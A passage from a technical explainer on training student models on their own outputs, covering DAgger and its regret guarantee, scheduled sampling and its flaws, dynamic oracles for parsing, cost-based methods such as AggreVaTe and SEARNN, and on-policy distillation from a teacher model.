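| 9 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 | 1 | expert writes 1 | – | – |
| 9 8 7 5 | 4 | – | expert writes 4 | student writes 4 |
| 9 8 7 5 4 | 3 | – | student writes 2 | student writes 3 |
| 9 8 7 5 4 2 | 1 | – | expert writes 1 | – |
| 9 8 7 5 4 3 | 2 | – | – | student writes 1 |

The three rounds add eight, six and six rows. By round 3 the student has table entries for "9 8 7 5" and "9 8 7 5 4", so it gets two tokens further before it has to guess again. The expert helped by taking the turn at "9 8 7 5" in round 2 and extending the text to "9 8 7 5 4", which the student would have reached by guessing only one time in nine.

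This student still has no entry for "9 8 7 5 4 3 2" and needs at least one more round. A lookup table needs a separate entry for every wrong prefix, and real text has far too many of them, so DAgger relies on the student to generalise. The correct countdown fits both the rule "subtract one from the last digit" and the rule "the fifth digit is 5, the sixth is 4, and so on". The single row with prefix "9 8 7 5" and label 4 rules out the second rule, which no number of correct countdowns could do.

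### Why at least one student must be good

Ross and colleagues analyse the loop as a game of online learning, in which a learner makes a choice, finds out how good it was, and then chooses again. In round $i$ the learner commits to a student $\hat\pi_i$. Only then does it receive the round's loss function, $\ell_i(\pi)=\mathbb E_{s\sim d_i}[\ell(s,\pi)]$, which is the error of any policy $\pi$ on the prefixes $d_i$ that came up in that round. The learner's average regret is

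$$\gamma_N=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;-\;\underbrace{\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi)}_{\varepsilon_N}.$$

The first term is the students' average error in their own rounds. The second, $\varepsilon_N$, is the error of the best single policy on the prefixes from all rounds together. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret tends to zero as the number of rounds grows, even if an opponent chooses the losses.

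If the students write their own texts, $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is the error of student $i$ on its own prefixes. The smallest of these errors cannot exceed their average, so

$$\min_i \ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;=\;\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N .$$

For example, suppose four students have errors of 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.09 on their own prefixes, an average of 0.14. If the best single policy has an average error of 0.04 on the same prefixes, the regret is 0.10. At least one student must have an error no higher than the 0.14 average, even if the students don't improve steadily. Here the third student has the lowest error, 0.05.

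Retraining on all the data is an online strategy called follow-the-leader, which always picks the policy that would have done best so far. This strategy has low regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards in every direction at least as much as some fixed parabola. In that case, the batch from round $n$, which is only about $1/n$ of the data, can shift the minimum only slightly, so the average regret over $N$ rounds falls roughly as $1/N$.

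Mixing in the expert adds a penalty, because the student then trains on prefixes it did not reach alone. The penalty is

$$\frac{2\ell_{\max}}{N}\Big[n_\beta+T\sum_{i>n_\beta}\beta_i\Big],$$

where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss and $n_\beta$ is the number of rounds with a mixing rate above $1/T$. For texts of 1,000 tokens and $\ell_{\max}=1$, it comes to $2/N$ if the expert acts only in round 1, about $24/N$ if the mixing rate halves each round, and about $151/N$ if it falls by 10% each round. After 20 rounds the last two exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

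Together with the $uT\varepsilon$ bound, the result implies that after on the order of $uT$ rounds, the best student's cost exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant.

### What the guarantee requires

The loss must be strongly convex and bounded, there must be enough rounds, and some policy in the class must have a low error on all the prefixes that came up. With unlimited texts per round, the number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to $T$. Limiting the texts adds a sampling error. Under the general bound, reducing this error to $1/T$ with 95% confidence at $T=1{,}000$ takes about six million texts in total.

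Neural networks fail most of these conditions. Their loss is not convex in the parameters, so retraining may not find the policy that best fits the data. The next-token loss has no upper limit. Nobody runs thousands of rounds with a large model. A big enough network may well be able to represent a policy with low error on all the prefixes, but a student much smaller than its teacher may not. For language models, the theorem is a reason to try the method but does not guarantee that it will work.

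DAgger often learns faster than the theory predicts. Yan, Boots and Cheng (2020), in *Explaining Fast Improvement in Online Imitation Learning*, cite an off-road driving system that learned to imitate its expert in three rounds. They note that even simple models often violate strong convexity, for instance when the states are too similar or have too many features. For losses that are convex, smooth and non-negative, they prove that the error approaches its limit at a rate of about $1/N+\sqrt{\xi/N}$, where $\xi$ is the error of the best policy in the class. If the class contains a near-perfect policy, the rate is close to $1/N$ even without strong convexity. The expert stays the same, so a policy that matches it has a low loss in every round. The theorem requires convexity, so it does not cover neural networks.

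The guarantee also covers only the best student in the sequence, whereas practitioners often keep the last one. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, constructed a task in which the students get steadily worse. The task has two steps, and each student is a single number $x$, used as the action in both. The first state is 0, the second is ten times the first action, and the expert always picks the action equal to the state, so the student with $x=0$ matches the expert at both steps.

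Suppose the first student has $x=1$ instead. It reaches state 10, where the expert's label is 10. With a squared penalty, DAgger averages the labels 0 and 10 and produces a student with $x=5$. That student reaches state 50, and the next three students have $x=15$, 35 and 70. (Cheng and Boots study a related algorithm that puts no penalty on the first action, for which the values of $x$ are 1, 10, 55 and 220.) This is consistent with the theorem because no single $x$ fits all the states that came up, so $\varepsilon_N$ is large even though the class contains a perfect policy.

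Cheng and Boots show that regularisation can make such a sequence of policies converge. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (Lee, Laskey and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that adjusts the strength of regularisation during training. The method reduced the swings between successive policies in simulated balancing and walking tasks.

A student with a low error on its own states may still do badly, because DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) imagine a student driving near a cliff. If it drives off at once, the expert is easy to imitate from then on, since the expert just goes straight. Their alternative, AggreVaTe, labels an action with the total cost the expert would incur after it. However, this can draw the student to a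 narrow cliff road that only the expert can manage, because the expert's costs there are low.

### Forward training, SEARN and SMILe

Forward training, which Ross and Bagnell proposed in 2010, uses a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns to predict the expert's first token. It then generates first tokens, the expert labels each one with the token that should come next, and the second policy trains on those labels. The process repeats for every later step. Each policy trains on the same kind of prefix it will receive in use, which removes the mismatch between training and use. But a text of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 policies, and training cannot stop early because the later steps would have no policy.

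*Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé III, Langford and Marcu, 2009) presents SEARN, a method for tasks such as labelling each word of a sentence. SEARN starts with a policy that looks up the correct answers in the training data and gradually replaces it with learned classifiers. At every state the current policy reaches, SEARN tries each possible action, lets the policy complete the output, and records how much worse the result is than with the best action. A new classifier learns from these costs and makes a random share $\alpha$ of the decisions, while the old policy makes the rest. The paper's theorem sets $\alpha=1/T^3$ and requires $2T^3\ln T$ rounds, which is about 2,100 for a word of eight letters and 14 billion for a text of 1,000 tokens. Daumé III and colleagues called these values pessimistic and chose their own using held-out data.

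SMILe, also from Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper, starts with the expert making every decision. In each round it trains a new policy on the states that the current mixture reaches and gives that policy part of the expert's share. The final mixture leaves out the expert but retains every learned policy, including the bad ones. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 20 rounds, the first policy, which trained only on states the expert reached, makes 11% of the final mixture's decisions, while the newest makes 1.5%.

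DAgger pools the data instead of the policies. It produces a single policy with no random switching, and early students affect it only through the states they reached. In theory, the number of rounds it needs grows about as $T$, compared with $T^2\log T$ for SMILe. It also needs only one expert label per state, whereas SEARN must complete the text once for every possible action.

### Karts, Mario and handwriting

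Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game. A person supplied the correct joystick position for each image, and a linear model learned to steer at constant speed around a track floating in space. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were much alike and did not show how to recover from mistakes. After 20 rounds, the policy trained with SMILe still fell off the track about twice per lap. With DAgger, the expert was in control only in the first round. The DAgger policy almost never fell off after five rounds and never did after 15.

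In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The students saw only features of recent screen images, and four linear classifiers decided which buttons to press. A stage was about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, and the score was the average distance covered. Behaviour cloning stopped improving because Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so its recordings never showed how to get free of one. DAgger's students learned how after getting stuck during training.

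The best schedule for Mario halved the mixing rate each round and scored 3,030. Using the expert only in round 1 scored 2,980. When the rate fell by 10% per round, the policy learned much more slowly and was still improving after 20 rounds. Ross and colleagues suggest that occasional expert actions freed Mario when he was stuck, which produced more varied data. But the 50-unit difference is weak evidence, because the halving schedule was the best of nine they tried. They recommend using the expert only in round 1, which they say is often the best schedule in practice.

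The third task, handwriting recognition, is the closest to language generation. The dataset had about 6,600 words, and the student read each word from left to right, using its prediction of the previous letter to help predict the next. Predicting each letter independently gave 82% accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter, which is teacher forcing, gave 83.6%. DAgger gave 85.5%, or about 12% fewer errors than teacher forcing, and SEARN did about as well at its best setting.

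These experiments tested DAgger under favourable conditions. The students were regularised linear models, which come much closer to meeting the convexity conditions than neural networks do. Expert labels were also easy to get. In handwriting recognition, the correct letter at each position is the same whatever the student predicted before it, which is rarely true of the next word in a text.

### Rounds, mixing and old data

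With a fixed number of labels, many small rounds keep the data close to what the current student does, while a few large rounds require less retraining. The theory favours small rounds, because the sampling error depends on the total number of texts and the regret depends on the number of rounds. But Cheng and Boots point out that choosing the best student is less reliable when each round has few texts. Small rounds therefore need a separate validation set at the end.

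Even a small mixing rate can have a large effect on a long text. At a rate of 10%, the expert writes about 100 of 1,000 tokens, and the student rarely writes many tokens in a row. Even at 1%, the student writes only about one in 23,000 texts of that length alone. Slow drift may then never show up in the data. A sensible default is to use the expert alone in round 1 and the student alone afterwards, adding some mixing if early students get stuck. For agents, switching between expert and student by whole turns is more practical than switching by tokens.

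Old labels remain correct as long as the expert doesn't change, and keeping them stabilises training. In Mario, a version of SEARN that replaced its whole policy each round, and so learned only from the latest states, was unstable. The same version did well on handwriting, where the student's earlier output affects only a small part of the input. Keeping all the data makes each round take longer than the last. With one pass through the data per round, retraining from scratch over 20 equal rounds processes 210 batches, compared with 20 if each round used only new labels. Old data can also use up a small student's capacity on states it no longer visits. The guarantee doesn't require full retraining, because it holds for any no-regret algorithm, including one that updates the current student on each new batch.

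### Letting a person take over

Labelling every state is a lot of work for a human expert, and random switching makes it harder. A driver whose steering takes effect only some of the time gets confusing feedback and may start to overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the human decide when to intervene. The student drives until the human takes the wheel, and the human then has full control until the car is safe again. Only the human's actions during these recoveries go into the dataset.

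Kelly and colleagues trained a car to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. All methods started with 10,000 human labels and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. For DAgger, the mixing rate started at 0.85 and fell by 15% each round. In tests on a real car, behaviour cloning had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that they had too little test data for firm conclusions. Since the label budgets were nearly equal, the experiment mainly shows that HG-DAgger used labels better, rather than that it needed fewer. HG-DAgger also requires the human to watch the whole time and react quickly.

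### Letting the student ask for help

Other variants monitor the student automatically and decide when to call the human. EnsembleDAgger trains several copies of the student on different samples of the data and calls the human when their actions disagree. SafeDAgger does so when it predicts a large gap between the student's action and the expert's. LazyDAgger builds on SafeDAgger but makes each intervention last longer, so the human switches tasks less often.

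*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) combines disagreement between copies of the student with an estimate of the risk that the student will fail from its current state. The risk estimate catches familiar but delicate moments, such as lowering a ring over a peg. The user sets how often the robot may ask for help, and the software derives the thresholds from that limit.

The comparison of methods used a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a ring and threads it over a peg. The figures for human effort are averages per successful training episode.

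| Method | Who starts an intervention | Interventions | Human actions | Human share of all actions | Later success without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | – | – | 24% |
| SafeDAgger | Software | 3.89 | 19.8 | 18% | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | Software | 1.46 | 13.2 | 11% | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | Human | 1.49 | 20.3 | 17% | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Software | 0.88 | 43.6 | 42% | 73% |

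All four interactive methods use less than half as many labels as the original DAgger, which requires one at every step. Hoque and colleagues write that every interactive method substantially outperformed behaviour cloning, but in their table SafeDAgger only equalled it.

ThriftyDAgger needed 41% fewer interventions than HG-DAgger but more than twice as many human actions, so some of its higher success rate may come from having more data. Hoque and colleagues measure the total burden on the human as the time lost in switching plus the time spent acting. By that measure, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden than HG-DAgger only if the human loses more than about 38 time steps per switch. Someone called away from other work could lose that much time, but someone already watching the robot probably wouldn't.

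In a second experiment, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, they made 25% fewer interventions and 9% fewer actions than with HG-DAgger, and the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks instead of 5.1. The benefit is clearer in this experiment because watching three robots at once is hard.

With a fixed threshold on disagreement, the student can keep requesting help after it has become competent. *AIM*, the method in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), instead learns to predict when a human would intervene, so its requests become rarer as the student improves. Another way to reduce the expert's work is to make better use of recorded interventions. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a system called Sirius that uses the history of interventions to weight each recorded action in training.

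Uncertainty works as a trigger only if the student is uncertain when it is wrong. The countdown student with the lookup table would query the expert at "9 8 7 5", because it gives nine digits the same probability. A student that answers a request for French in English might never query the expert, since each English word follows naturally from the last and every copy of the student may predict it. Some randomly chosen prefixes should therefore go to the expert even when the student is confident.

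## Finding the right label after a mistake

Without an expert to query, DAgger has no labels for the student's own prefixes. Several methods derive these labels from the reference, the text the student was supposed to write.

### Keeping the reference token

The simplest method is scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2015. At each position, the method randomly extends the prefix with either the reference token or one the student picks, but the label is always the reference token at that position. The probability of using the reference token, in effect a mixing rate $\beta$, starts near 1 because an untrained student picks almost at random. It falls during training, for instance as $k/(k+e^{i/k})$ after $i$ updates.

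In the countdown, the fifth digit of the reference is 5. If the student has written "9 8 7 5", scheduled sampling therefore gives the label 5, although an expert would continue with 4. The later labels are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so training steers the student towards "9 8 7 5 5 4 3 2 1". The label 5 contradicts the rule "subtract one from the last digit" and supports the rule "the fifth digit is 5, the sixth is 4, and so on", which DAgger's label at this prefix ruled out.

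The same thing happens in prose whenever the student adds or drops a word. If the reference is "the dog ran home" and the student has written "the big", the label for the next word is "ran", because it is the third word of the reference. Labels chosen by position are correct when each output belongs to a fixed position in the input, as with slices of recorded speech or the letters of a handwritten word.

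### Huszár's objection

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that scheduled sampling can lead to the wrong model even with unlimited data and a student that can represent any distribution. His proof uses texts of two tokens. Let $p$ be the distribution of the training texts and $q$ the student's. If the first token $z$ comes from the reference, the label has the distribution $p(w_2\mid z)$, as it should. If the student picked $z$, the label still comes from the reference, whose first token the student never saw. The prefix then carries no information about the label, which follows $p(w_2)$, the overall distribution of second tokens. Training therefore minimises

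$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p(w_1)\,\|\,q(w_1)\big]+\beta\,\mathbb E_{z\sim p}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(w_2\mid z)\,\|\,q(w_2\mid z)\big]+(1-\beta)\,\mathbb E_{z\sim q}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(w_2)\,\|\,q(w_2\mid z)\big],$$

where KL is the KL divergence.

Bengio and colleagues did not pass the loss on later tokens back through the student's choice of $z$. Only the first term then affects $q(w_1)$, and it is smallest when $q(w_1)=p(w_1)$. The other two terms pull $q(w_2\mid z)$ towards two different distributions, and their weighted sum is smallest at the weighted average

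$$q^*(w_2\mid z)=\beta\,p(w_2\mid z)+(1-\beta)\,p(w_2).$$

Suppose half the training texts are "ice cream" and half are "hot dog". With $\beta=1$, the student learns to always write "dog" after "hot". With $\beta=0.5$, it writes "hot cream" in a quarter of the texts that begin with "hot", and this share rises to half as $\beta$ approaches 0. Huszár concluded that scheduled sampling leads a model to memorise which tokens are common at each position and to ignore the prefix. He accepted that such a model might recover from mistakes more easily, since it hardly depends on the prefix.

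The objection matters most when one input has many correct outputs. When an input has only one correct output, as in the countdown, the perfect model still minimises the loss, but an imperfect student gets the label 5 after "9 8 7 5".

### Captions, parse trees and translations

Bengio and colleagues tested scheduled sampling on image captions, using 75,000 training images and 5,000 others for evaluation. Both scores in the table measure overlap with captions written by people.

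| Tokens in the training prefixes | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Reference mixed with random words | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Reference mixed with the student's words (scheduled sampling) | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Student's words only | 11.2 | 49.7 |

Random words contain no information about the student's typical mistakes, yet they produced about a fifth of the gain in BLEU-4 and more than half of that in CIDEr. Some of the benefit is therefore ordinary regularisation, as Schmidt argued. The failure in the last row fits Huszár's analysis, although Bengio and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of learning under those conditions. An entry that used scheduled sampling still won the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. Huszár suspected that training had stopped before reaching the flawed optimum.

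Bengio and colleagues also trained a network to write out the grammatical structure of a sentence as a string of symbols. Scheduled sampling raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 86.5 to 88.1. Most sentences have a single correct structure, so Huszár's objection is weak here. But the training set had only 40,000 sentences, and Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether the improvement came from reducing exposure bias or from reducing overfitting.

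Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2017) later found, in *SEARNN*, that scheduled sampling did not improve German–English translation, even with a careful schedule that the method's inventors had suggested. A sentence has many good translations, which differ in word order and length, so the reference word at the same position is often the wrong label.

Scheduled sampling can also slow training. It did not noticeably slow Bengio's recurrent network, which already read its input one token at a time. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that the method is inherently sequential, because each token the student picks depends on the mixed prefix before it. In its original form, it would prevent a modern network from training on all positions of a text at once.

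### Data as Demonstrator

Same-position labels make more sense for numerical forecasts. *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015) introduced Data as Demonstrator, a version of DAgger that uses these labels and involves no expert. A model that predicts a system's next state starts at the beginning of a recording and runs on its own predictions. The algorithm pairs each predicted state with the recorded state one step later, adds these pairs to the dataset and retrains the model.

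The method inherits DAgger's guarantee, which is only as good as the best single model on all the collected pairs. Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues warn in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification* that the pairs may conflict. For example, a countdown student that looks only at the last digit would get the label 4 after the 5 in the correct text but the label 5 after the 5 in "9 8 7 5", and it could not match both.

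A test of Data as Demonstrator used linear models of a slot car's position on its track. In one recording, ordinary training gave a model whose largest eigenvalue was 1.0122, so an error in the corresponding direction grows by 1.2% per step, or about 38-fold over 300 steps. Data as Demonstrator reduced the largest eigenvalue to 0.9986, so errors shrank. The typical error 300 steps ahead fell from 0.541 to 0.029, but the error 50 steps ahead barely changed. In a second recording, the ordinary model was already stable. Data as Demonstrator reduced the error 300 steps ahead by only about 9%, and it made some shorter-range predictions worse.

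In forecasting, pulling the model back to the recorded path is the right correction because a forecast should match the recording at every moment. The same correction is not always right in language generation, because a sentence can be one word longer than its reference and still be correct.

### The best result still within reach

A better label requires a way to score the finished text. The right label is then any token that still allows the best score possible after the mistake. Different scoring methods can lead to different labels, even in the countdown.

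| What the score counts | Best label after "9 8 7 5" | Best finished text |
|---|---|---|
| Positions that differ from the reference | 5 | 9 8 7 5 5 4 3 2 1 |
| Insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to reach the reference | 4, 5 or 6 | The text above, 9 8 7 5 4 3 2 1, or 9 8 7 5 6 5 4 3 2 1 |
| Steps at which the digit does not fall by one | 4 | 9 8 7 5 4 3 2 1 |

Computing such labels exactly is practical in dependency parsing, which links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on, called its head. In "He wrote her a letter.", the head of "a" is "letter", and the head of "he", "her", "letter" and the full stop is "wrote". The arc-eager parser reads from left to right and keeps unfinished words on a stack. It has four moves:

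- SHIFT puts the next word on the stack.
- LEFT-ARC makes the next word the head of the top word on the stack, and removes the top word.
- RIGHT-ARC makes the top word the head of the next word, and puts the next word on the stack.
- REDUCE removes the top word if it already has a head.

The parser cannot undo a link, just as a language model cannot delete a token. The usual training labels came from a static oracle, a rule that is correct only as long as the parser has followed one standard sequence of moves. Goldberg and Nivre (2012), in *A Dynamic Oracle for Arc-Eager Dependency Parsing*, replaced it with an oracle that is correct in any state. They count the reference links that a parse lacks and define the cost of a move $m$ as

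$$\text{cost}(m)=\big(\text{fewest missing links possible after }m\big)-\big(\text{fewest missing links possible before }m\big).$$

Every move with zero cost is a valid label.

In their example, the parser wrongly uses SHIFT on "her" instead of linking "her" to "wrote", so that link is permanently lost. The parser then correctly attaches "a" to "letter". The stack now has "her" on top and "wrote" below it, and the next word is "letter".

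| Move | Consequence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | "letter" can no longer be linked to "wrote" | 1 |
| RIGHT-ARC | "letter" gets the wrong head, "her" | 1 |
| LEFT-ARC | "her" gets the wrong head, "letter", and leaves the stack | 0 |
| REDUCE | Not allowed, since "her" has no head | – |

LEFT-ARC creates a false link, but it rules out no further reference links because "her" had already lost its correct head. It also brings "wrote" back to the top of the stack, where it can still become the head of "letter" and the full stop. The final parse lacks one reference link. The static oracle would choose SHIFT here, and the resulting parse would lack three.

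Goldberg and Nivre trained a parser on states it had reached through its own mistakes, labeling each state with the moves that did not worsen the best parse it could still reach. The share of words with the correct head and link type was on average more than 1.2 percentage points higher than for parsers trained with static oracles, and almost 3 points higher on some datasets. Part of this gain may come from accepting several correct orders of moves where the static oracle allowed only one.

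The method also worked with neural networks. In *Training with Exploration Improves a Greedy Stack-LSTM Parser* (2016), a dynamic oracle raised the share of English words with the correct head from 92.8% to 93.6%, removing about a tenth of the errors. Parsers with dynamic oracles outperformed those with static ones in every comparison that used the same set of moves.

The exact loss from a move is easy to compute for the arc-eager parser because the links can be checked one by one. If each link in a legal parse is still possible, the whole parse is still possible, so the oracle only has to count the reference links that a move rules out. Other parsers need their own oracles. Goldberg and Nivre had no oracle for the widely used arc-standard system in *Training Deterministic Parsers with Non-Deterministic Oracles* (2013), but Goldberg, Sartorio and Satta found one in *A tabular method for dynamic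 oracles in transition-based parsing* (2014). For a translation scored by BLEU, Leblond and colleagues note that finding the best continuation often takes too much computation. The alternative is to estimate the loss from a token by finishing the text and scoring it.

### What copying the expert leaves out

Let $Q_E(s,a)$ be the expected cost of the rest of the text if the student writes token $a$ at prefix $s$ and the expert writes everything after it. In the earlier comparison of texts with two authors, moving the handover past step $t$ raises the cost by exactly the difference between the student's token and the expert's, with the expert finishing in both cases. Adding up the increases gives

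$$J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi_E)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E_{s\sim d_\theta^{\,t},\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[Q_E(s,a)-Q_E\big(s,\pi_E(s)\big)\Big].$$

This is an equality, and the $uT\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ bound follows from it by counting every disagreement with the expert at the maximum cost $u$. DAgger reduces the number of disagreements but does not weight them by cost.

If the student can match the expert everywhere, both approaches lead to the same policy. A weaker student has to make some mistakes, and the cost determines which ones are better. Suppose one student disagrees with the expert on 5% of tokens, but only by choosing slightly worse synonyms, each of which adds 0.01 to the cost. Another disagrees on 1% of tokens by dropping minus signs, and each omission adds 5. Over 1,000 tokens, the first student's extra cost is 0.5 and the second's is 50. The second student still scores better under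 DAgger because it disagrees with the expert less often.

AggreVaTe, Ross and Bagnell's method, trains on the cost itself. The student writes up to a randomly chosen position and tries one token there. The expert then finishes the text, and the total cost from that position becomes the token's label, so each label takes one completion. After enough rounds, the best student's extra cost is at most $T$ times the average extra cost per step that the best policy in the class incurs on the collected prefixes, with no factor $u$.

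These labels are too optimistic when the expert is much better than the student, as with the narrow cliff road that only the expert can manage. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) addressed this with LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search). The student writes the prefix, and the algorithm tries every possible next token. For each one, a coin toss decides whether a reference policy or the student finishes the text. The student's completions include the mistakes it would make after a risky route. They also let the student improve on a poor reference policy. Chang and colleagues prove that if only the reference policy finishes the texts, a student can look perfect in training even though changing a single decision would improve it by an arbitrarily large amount.

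*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) argues that mixing the two kinds of guidance in this way causes theoretical problems. Its version for large language models trains for a set number of rounds on AggreVaTe-style costs and then switches to reinforcement learning.

### Counting completions

Leblond and colleagues adapted LOLS to recurrent networks. At each step, their SEARNN algorithm tries every token, finishes the text, and scores the result against the reference with the metric used in the final test. The training target is either the best-scoring token or a distribution that gives better-scoring tokens more probability. With $|A|$ possible tokens and $T$ steps, one text needs $|A|\,T$ completions. In the table, the length of the translations and both numbers for the language model are assumptions.

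| Task | Tokens tried per step | Steps | Completions per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a handwritten word | 26 | 15 | 390 |
| Correcting spelling | 43 | 10 | 430 |
| Translation, all English words in the vocabulary | 22,822 | 20 | 456,440 |
| Translation, 25 sampled words | 25 | 20 | 500 |
| Answer by a large language model | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 million |

The completions in the last row would average about 500 tokens, so labelling one answer would take about 50 billion tokens. DAgger needs 1,000 labels for the same answer and no completions. AggreVaTe reduces the computation by trying only one token per prefix, but this leaves most tokens unlabelled, and Ross and Bagnell's guarantee for random trials weakens with the square root of the vocabulary size. Leblond and colleagues found that trying only five tokens per step kept essentially all of the benefit for handwriting and spelling.

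With completions for every token, SEARNN reduced the share of wrong letters in handwritten words from 2.8% to 1.0%. The source of the prefixes mattered in the spelling task, where random characters replaced half of the input. Ordinary training had an error of 41.9%. When the student finished every text, SEARNN had an error of 43.2% with prefixes from the reference and about 37% with prefixes from the student.

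In translation, SEARNN raised the BLEU score from 24.8 to 26.8. With dropout, a common protection against overfitting, the gain was smaller, from 27.4 to 28.2. But these runs used prefixes from the reference, because the student's own prefixes had given poor results. The improvement therefore comes from scoring tokens by their consequences, and can't come from training on flawed prefixes. Leblond and colleagues suggest that their reference policy may have been too weak to give useful guidance after a bad start. (To finish a translation, it used a simple heuristic based on the reference.)

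### People and teacher models

A person or a strong language model can judge a flawed prefix without a reference or a scoring formula. A person may also use hidden information, like the technician who knew which server had failed. A teacher model receives only its prompt and the student's text, so the prompt has to include the correct answer if the teacher is to use it.

People label less consistently than a teacher model. After "9 8 7 5", one person might continue with 4 and another might write "sorry, 6". Both continuations are fine, but if six out of ten people choose the first, no student can agree with more than 60% of the labels at this prefix, and DAgger counts the remaining 40% as error. A teacher model gives the same label every time, and that label includes the probabilities of both options. However, if the teacher makes the same mistake every time, the student learns it.

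The largest difference between a person and a teacher model is the time they need. At ten seconds per label, a person would need almost three hours to label every prefix of a 1,000-token text. A teacher model can process the finished text in one pass and return its probabilities at every position. A person could save time by rewriting the text from the first mistake onwards, but then only the first new token would label a prefix the student wrote, because all later prefixes would include the person's own tokens.

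| Source of the label | Information it uses | Consistency | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token at the same position | The reference and the position | Fixed for each reference, but references for the same input may conflict | Almost nothing | Wrong when the student's text is out of step with the reference |
| Dynamic oracle | The reference, the score and the student's whole output so far | Exact | A quick calculation | Needs a separate derivation for each task |
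| Scored completions | The reference or another way to score finished texts | Varies with the completions | One completion per token tried | Misleading if the policy that finishes the text is much better or worse than the student |
| Human corrector | The text and outside knowledge | Varies between people and over time | Highest per label | Too slow to label every token |
| Teacher model | The prompt and the student's text | Repeatable, including its mistakes | One pass over the text for all positions | May give bad advice after a mistake |

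The last weakness is serious because a teacher that labels a weak student's work reads the kind of text that led to self-conditioning even in very large models.

### Combining the reference with a teacher

*Mitigating exposure bias in large language model distillation* (Pozzi, Incremona and colleagues, 2025) combines reference tokens with a teacher's probabilities in a method called DaD-DAgger. The student receives 128 tokens of real text and writes ten more. Each new prefix gets two labels: the reference token at the same position, with weight $\alpha$, and the teacher's probabilities, with weight $1-\alpha$. The student was a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters, and the teacher was a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion. Pozzi and colleagues trained them separately on an extract from a fantasy novel and on plot summaries of four science fiction series, with 80,000 to 135,000 tokens in each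 collection.

The best perplexity for each collection was 1% to 5% lower than with ordinary distillation on correct prefixes. But perplexity does not show whether the student handled its own mistakes better.

To test that, Pozzi and colleagues let the student write ten tokens and measured how much probability it gave to the reference token at each position. The resulting loss was about 7% lower on two collections with all the weight on the reference ($\alpha=1$) than with all of it on the teacher ($\alpha=0$). But this test has the same flaw as scheduled sampling. The tokens the student draws carry no extra information about the reference, so a student can get the best score by ignoring them. The measure therefore favours students trained on reference labels, whether or not they write better text.

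A third measure, GPT-4o's grade for the style and coherence of the continuations, avoids this problem. On the two collections that Pozzi and colleagues discuss in detail, the grade was highest at $\alpha=0.75$, and at $\alpha=1$ it was slightly lower than with the teacher alone. This is some evidence that reference tokens are useful alongside a teacher but a poor substitute for one. The evidence comes from small models and ten-token continuations, which leave little room for errors to accumulate.

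## Having a teacher model score the student's own text

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text that the student wrote, and the student trains on those scores. Developers use it to shrink large models, merge several specialists into one model, and restore skills that later training damaged.

### One update from start to finish

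1. Draw a batch of prompts. They need no reference answers.
2. Let the student answer each prompt by sampling, and store the probability it gave to each token it picked.
3. Run the teacher once over the prompt and the student's answer to get its next-token probabilities at every position.
4. At every position in the answer, calculate a loss from the two sets of probabilities.
5. Adjust the student's parameters to reduce the loss. Then discard the answers and start again with the adjusted student.

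*On-Policy Distillation*, a study published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, uses 64 prompts per batch and four answers per prompt by default. It illustrates the scoring with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The much larger teacher gave low probabilities to the tokens that began each misleading phrase. The wrong final answer got no penalty because it followed predictably from the reasoning before it. A token therefore scores well if it is a likely continuation of the text so far, even if it is wrong.

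### Forward and reverse KL at one position

Let the teacher take the expert's place, so that $\pi_E(a\mid s)$ is its probability for token $a$ at prefix $s$. The two usual losses are

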